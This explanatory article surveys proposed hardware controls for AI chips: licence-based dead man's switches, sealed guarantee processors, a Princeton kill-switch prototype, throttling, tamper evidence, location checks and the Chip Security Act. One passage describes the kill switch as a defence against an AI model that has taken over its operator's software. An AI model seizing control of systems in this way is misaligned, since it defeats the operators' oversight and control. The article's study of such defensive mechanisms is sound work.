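Petrie's 2025 design spreads thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip rather than relying on a single firmware check, which would give an attacker a single target. Each block has its own random-number generator, licence check and allowance, and performs a simple but essential task, such as adding numbers or routing data left or right. If the blocks stop, the chip's calculations go wrong. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits next to them.

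Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would then use 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100, and about the same share of its area. The blocks in the main design hold only the public key, so they contain no secret for an attacker to read.

The design is a dead man's switch because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded from radio and disconnected from the internet.

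Petrie considers two kinds of opponent. The main one is a well-funded non-state group, such as a secret project with $1 billion, that wants to unlock many chips without being noticed. The second is a state that attacks chips openly, which he calls the ambitious threat model. The state may have helped design or manufacture the chips and may know secret weaknesses in the cryptography.

The stated goal is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. A group with $1 billion could spend $100,000 on each of 10,000 chips, over three times the $30,000 price used in earlier examples. Unlocking a chip would therefore have to be very expensive to stop such a group. The goal doesn't cover a thief who needs only ten chips to run a stolen model.

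### A flaw that every block shares

In computer security, the defender usually has to stop every attack, because a single success is enough for the attacker. Petrie argues that his design reverses this because the attacker has to get past every block, but that holds only if the blocks fail independently.

Suppose a chip has ten checks, and an attack on each one works half the time. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, the chance of getting past all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Now suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that all ten checks share a flaw that lets the attacker past every one. The chance of a bypass becomes

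0.05 + 0.95 × (1/1,024) ≈ 5.1 per cent.

With 10,000 checks instead of ten, the second term is almost zero, but the result is still 5 per cent, and adding blocks can't reduce it further.

Blocks can share a flaw in several ways. A manufacturer would normally copy one circuit thousands of times, including any mistake in it. The blocks all use the same public key, so anyone who steals the signing key can unlock every one. The designers might also overlook a route through the chip that no block controls, or someone at the factory might add one.

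Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block. Some would use different signature schemes, and others would replace cryptography with a long list of secret bits that the authoriser also knows. If a chip had three kinds, each with a 5 per cent chance of a hidden flaw, and an attacker had to defeat all three, the chance that all three were flawed would be 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. For this to work, the three kinds must be independent, and each must control something the chip can't do without.

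This mixture became more important in December 2026, when US agencies announced flaws that may affect the elliptic-curve signatures that the main block checks. A manufacturer could not replace the signature scheme in finished chips.

More blocks also make it more likely that a chip will wrongly shut down on an honest owner. If each of 10,000 blocks had a one-in-a-million chance per year of wrongly shutting down, about one chip in 100 would have a false trigger each year. Renewals could worry owners with secrets to protect, because the chip regularly sends out random-looking numbers that might hide stolen data. Petrie puts the amount at about 10 kilobytes, which is enough for about 600 blocks. A chip with 10,000 blocks would need to send about 160 kilobytes.

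### A second processor in a sealed box

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British research agency ARIA, proposes a different arrangement called FlexHEG. Each AI chip would be sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor. It could sign statements about what the AI chip had done, for example that a training run had stayed below some limit. It could also enforce rules, such as a licence requirement.

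If someone broke into the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the keys. It could also permanently ruin the AI chip by blowing many tiny fuses. The designers keep this circuit apart from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set it off remotely.

The guarantee processor could still stop the chip in a gentler way. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor might have to install a firmware update regularly, perhaps every three months, and block the chip if it doesn't. Whoever signs the updates could then stop every chip within three months by not issuing any.

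FlexHEG could also protect model weights. The guarantee processor would encrypt them before they left the enclosure, so only other approved devices could decrypt them. This would address stolen weights as well as stolen chips, which licensing alone does not. But opening a single enclosure could release the weights.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that "some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but they expect early versions to compromise on security. They want the enclosure to resist attacks even by states, but attackers have repeatedly bypassed the physical protection of commercial devices without breaking it. A sealed enclosure also makes repairs harder.

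### Circuits tested at Princeton

*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, by the Princeton student Forzani (April 2026), describes a kill switch that someone outside the chip can trigger. Forzani wrote it in RTL, code that engineers use to design circuits, and tested it with two small graphics processors, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The design is a prototype, and nobody manufactured the chip.

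A trusted monitor sends a 64-byte message to the switch. The switch checks the message with a secret key stored on the chip, and uses a counter to reject copies of earlier messages. If the message passes both checks, the switch disables or slows the processor. In tests, the switch accepted genuine messages and rejected repeated ones. The check takes about 1,376 clock cycles, roughly a microsecond on a modern chip, and the circuit would occupy less than a millionth of a large processor's area.

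Forzani's switch is meant to stop an AI model that has taken over the software on its operator's machine, which is a different danger from the one Petrie's addresses. It suits this purpose because it is hidden from both the model and the operating system. It does little against a thief, because the processor keeps running if no message arrives. Someone with a laboratory might also extract the secret key stored on the chip.

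In *The AI Kill Switch*, another Princeton thesis from the same month, Malek (2026) looked for ways to slow AI work without stopping the chip. Both students then joined a larger study, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026), which tested the idea on a simulated Nvidia A100. Delaying responses from the chip's shared cache, a fast store of recently used data, cut the speed of the calculations for writing an answer by about 80 per cent but hardly affected those for reading a prompt. Reducing the size of the cache mainly slowed the prompt-reading calculations.

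Slowing a chip after a false trigger does less damage than stopping it, because a hospital's system, for example, would still run. A thief could also keep using stolen chips, though after an 80 per cent cut in speed he would need 50 to run a model as fast as ten had before. Ma and Forzani assume that no attacker can alter the chip, but preventing this is the hardest part of the problem when the attacker owns the chip.

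### From paper to product

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D and speculative. Off-switches and FlexHEG's verifiable claims are both rated "requires R&D", which Ansari defines as technically plausible but without a working prototype. Software that checks a chip's location is rated "near-term". Ansari based the ratings on a review of published work, not on new tests.

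| Design | What stops the chip | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing in firmware | No valid licence | A detailed design; some chips already have the security features it needs |
| Thousands of security blocks | No valid licence | A design on paper |
| FlexHEG | A broken rule, a missed update or an opened enclosure | A design on paper |
| Forzani's kill switch | A message from a monitor | Circuit code, tested with two small processor designs |
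| Selective slowing | A trigger from a monitor | Simulations |
| Nvidia's location check | Nothing; it reports where the chip is | Software that Nvidia offers to customers |

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop full hardware controls. It would take four more years before enough chips had them, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

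Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a security block. A block would need extra circuits to stop attackers from learning about its calculations from its power use or making it skip a check. Such protection takes up space and power in smartcards and payment terminals. But even if each block needed three times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would use only 1.5 per cent of an H100's transistors. The design effort is probably a bigger obstacle than the number of transistors.

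Ansari's main proposal is to make tampering leave traces that inspectors can find later, rather than to require chips that nobody can tamper with. A state with a specialist laboratory can probably alter a few chips, though altering thousands one by one would be implausibly expensive. Similarly, the International Atomic Energy Agency can't stop a country from diverting nuclear material, but it uses seals, cameras and inspections to make diversion hard to hide.

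Tamper evidence is a sensible standard for an agreement between countries that admit inspectors and want to appear compliant. A seal is also easier to build than a lock that withstands a state. But a seal does nothing against a thief in a hidden facility, where no inspector will see it. Tamper evidence could support a treaty, but it can't replace an off-switch for stolen chips or weights.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* goes further by not relying on chips that both sides trust. Inspectors, who would again need access to the building, would record traffic on the data centre's network and evaluate the evidence on separate, disconnected machines. Seals and signing keys would be only one layer of defence.

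### "No kill switches"

Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, states in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its processors have no off-switches and shouldn't have them. It argues that a built-in switch is a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compares the switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake.

The company's historical example is the Clipper chip of 1993, an encryption device for which the US government would have held spare keys. The comparison is limited because Clipper was meant to let officials read private messages, whereas a licence check only has to stop a machine from running. Clipper's best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze found in 1994, let users keep the encryption while evading the government's access. This flaw is better evidence that users can evade a built-in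 control than that such a control exposes them to hackers.

Nvidia also objects to switches that work without the user's knowledge, but Petrie's design would be public, and the FlexHEG proposal calls for fully open designs that anyone can audit. A chip manufacturer could already stop its products with an update, as the makers of connected tractors and buses can. The owner can usually decline an update, but could not decline a licence check in the hardware. Nvidia is right about the single point of failure, because every one of these designs depends on somebody's signing key.

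### The H20 dispute

Nvidia published its statement during a dispute with China over the H20, a processor it designed to comply with US limits on exports to that country. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced that Washington would let it resume sales, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain possible backdoors in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking features in exported chips, and American experts who reportedly said that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature.

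Nvidia denied that the H20 had a backdoor, and the regulator published no evidence of one. In August, according to press reports, Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the chip, and Nvidia told suppliers to stop work on it. The H20 lost customers over the suspected backdoor, though the suspicion may have been partly a pretext, since China also wanted to promote its own chipmakers.

Supporters of licensing reply that it could increase sales. Petrie suggests that governments might allow exports they would otherwise ban if they could stop issuing licences later. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* makes a similar argument for location checks, but warns that governments might need extremely high confidence before relaxing any controls. Buyers would also have to accept the off-switch. A Chinese company that avoided the H20 because of a rumour would be unlikely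 to buy a chip with an openly declared American off-switch unless it had no alternative.

The FlexHEG design would let several governments share control, so that no government could stop the chips alone. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail and considers remote disablement politically speculative. Even the International Atomic Energy Agency, which works with its members' consent, can't switch off a reactor.

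### The signing key

Anyone who steals the authoriser's private key can issue unlimited licences. If the key is lost, nobody can issue any, and every chip that depends on it stops working permanently. Petrie discusses both dangers and recommends special hardware to guard the key, backups in different places, and signatures from several independent parties on each licence.

The number of signatures matters. Suppose five organisations each hold one key. Each key has a 1 per cent chance of being stolen and a 1 per cent chance of being lost, and these events are all independent.

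| Signatures needed | Chance that thieves can forge licences | Chance that nobody can issue licences |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Any three of five | About 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| All five | 1 in 10 billion | 4.9% |

Three out of five is the best of these options, as long as the organisations are independent. If all five used the same brand of key-storage device, a flaw in it could expose every key at once.

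A chip with the public key fixed in its circuits can't switch to a new one if the matching private key is stolen. Petrie suggests giving each batch of chips its own key, so that a stolen key unlocks only that batch. If the public key is stored in firmware instead, an update can replace it. But the key the manufacturer uses to sign firmware then becomes just as valuable, since anyone who had it could sign firmware that skips the licence check.

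### Chips that are already out there

Licensing could be added to existing chips only in its firmware version, and only if their owners installed it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the share of computing power without controls will fall as new chips replace old ones. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that growth continued and every chip made from today had an off-switch, chips without one would provide half of the total after ten months and about 4 per cent after four years.

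That would help against an organisation that needs a large share of the world's computing power, for example to train a leading model. It would do little against a thief who only wants to run a stolen model, because he could use a few old chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says such controls are meant to supplement export controls by reducing the number of smuggled chips that work, and that their designers don't expect perfect security.

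### Locating a chip without disabling it

The US Congress is close to requiring a way to check where exported AI chips are, which is much milder than an off-switch because the chips would keep working anywhere. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop AI chips from being smuggled to China. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Secretary of Commerce up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted.

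The mechanism does not have to be in the chip. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists the options as inspections, statements by the company and location signals. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that the Act's text calls for "periodic" inspections but not surprise ones, so a smuggler could prepare for them.

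The strictest option uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. If a server in Singapore receives the answer within 10 milliseconds of sending the number, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. Interference or a slow connection can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not closer. One study that Ansari cites estimated that a network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years.

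The method depends on a private key inside the chip, like the attestation keys that researchers extracted from Intel's server processors. Someone who extracted the chip's key could load it into a machine in an approved country, and that machine would answer in place of the smuggled chip.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. He has nothing in writing, and Newsroom America reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

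Nvidia's later actions support Foster's account. *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (IANS, 1 December 2026) reported that the company would require "neoclouds" (a newer kind of cloud company) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products for audits by the Commerce Department. In its statement against kill switches, Nvidia had defended optional software under the customer's control. The software is no longer optional for these customers, although it still doesn't switch anything off.

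Leaders of both chambers want to attach the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) covered China's objections in July. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October.

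Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). In *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Faisal (2026) described him as the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed and expected the final text within days. As of 5 December the Chip Security Act was not yet law. The AI Kill Switch Act, which gives the operator control of its switch, would not require one in chips either.

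When a smuggler disconnects a chip, it stops answering location checks, so auditors learn that it is missing and its owner can be denied more chips. The chip still computes, though, unless it also has a dead man's switch, which stops it when its licence runs out even if nobody has noticed that it is missing. An off-switch that triggers by mistake halts the owner's work, whereas an error in a location check leads to a phone call or an inspection.

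Neither detects what a chip is being used for. A chip in its approved location can still run stolen weights, or do work for a customer in a country that isn't allowed to buy the chip. In November the Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access because companies could get round export restrictions by renting computing power from data centres in third countries, where the chips would pass every location check.
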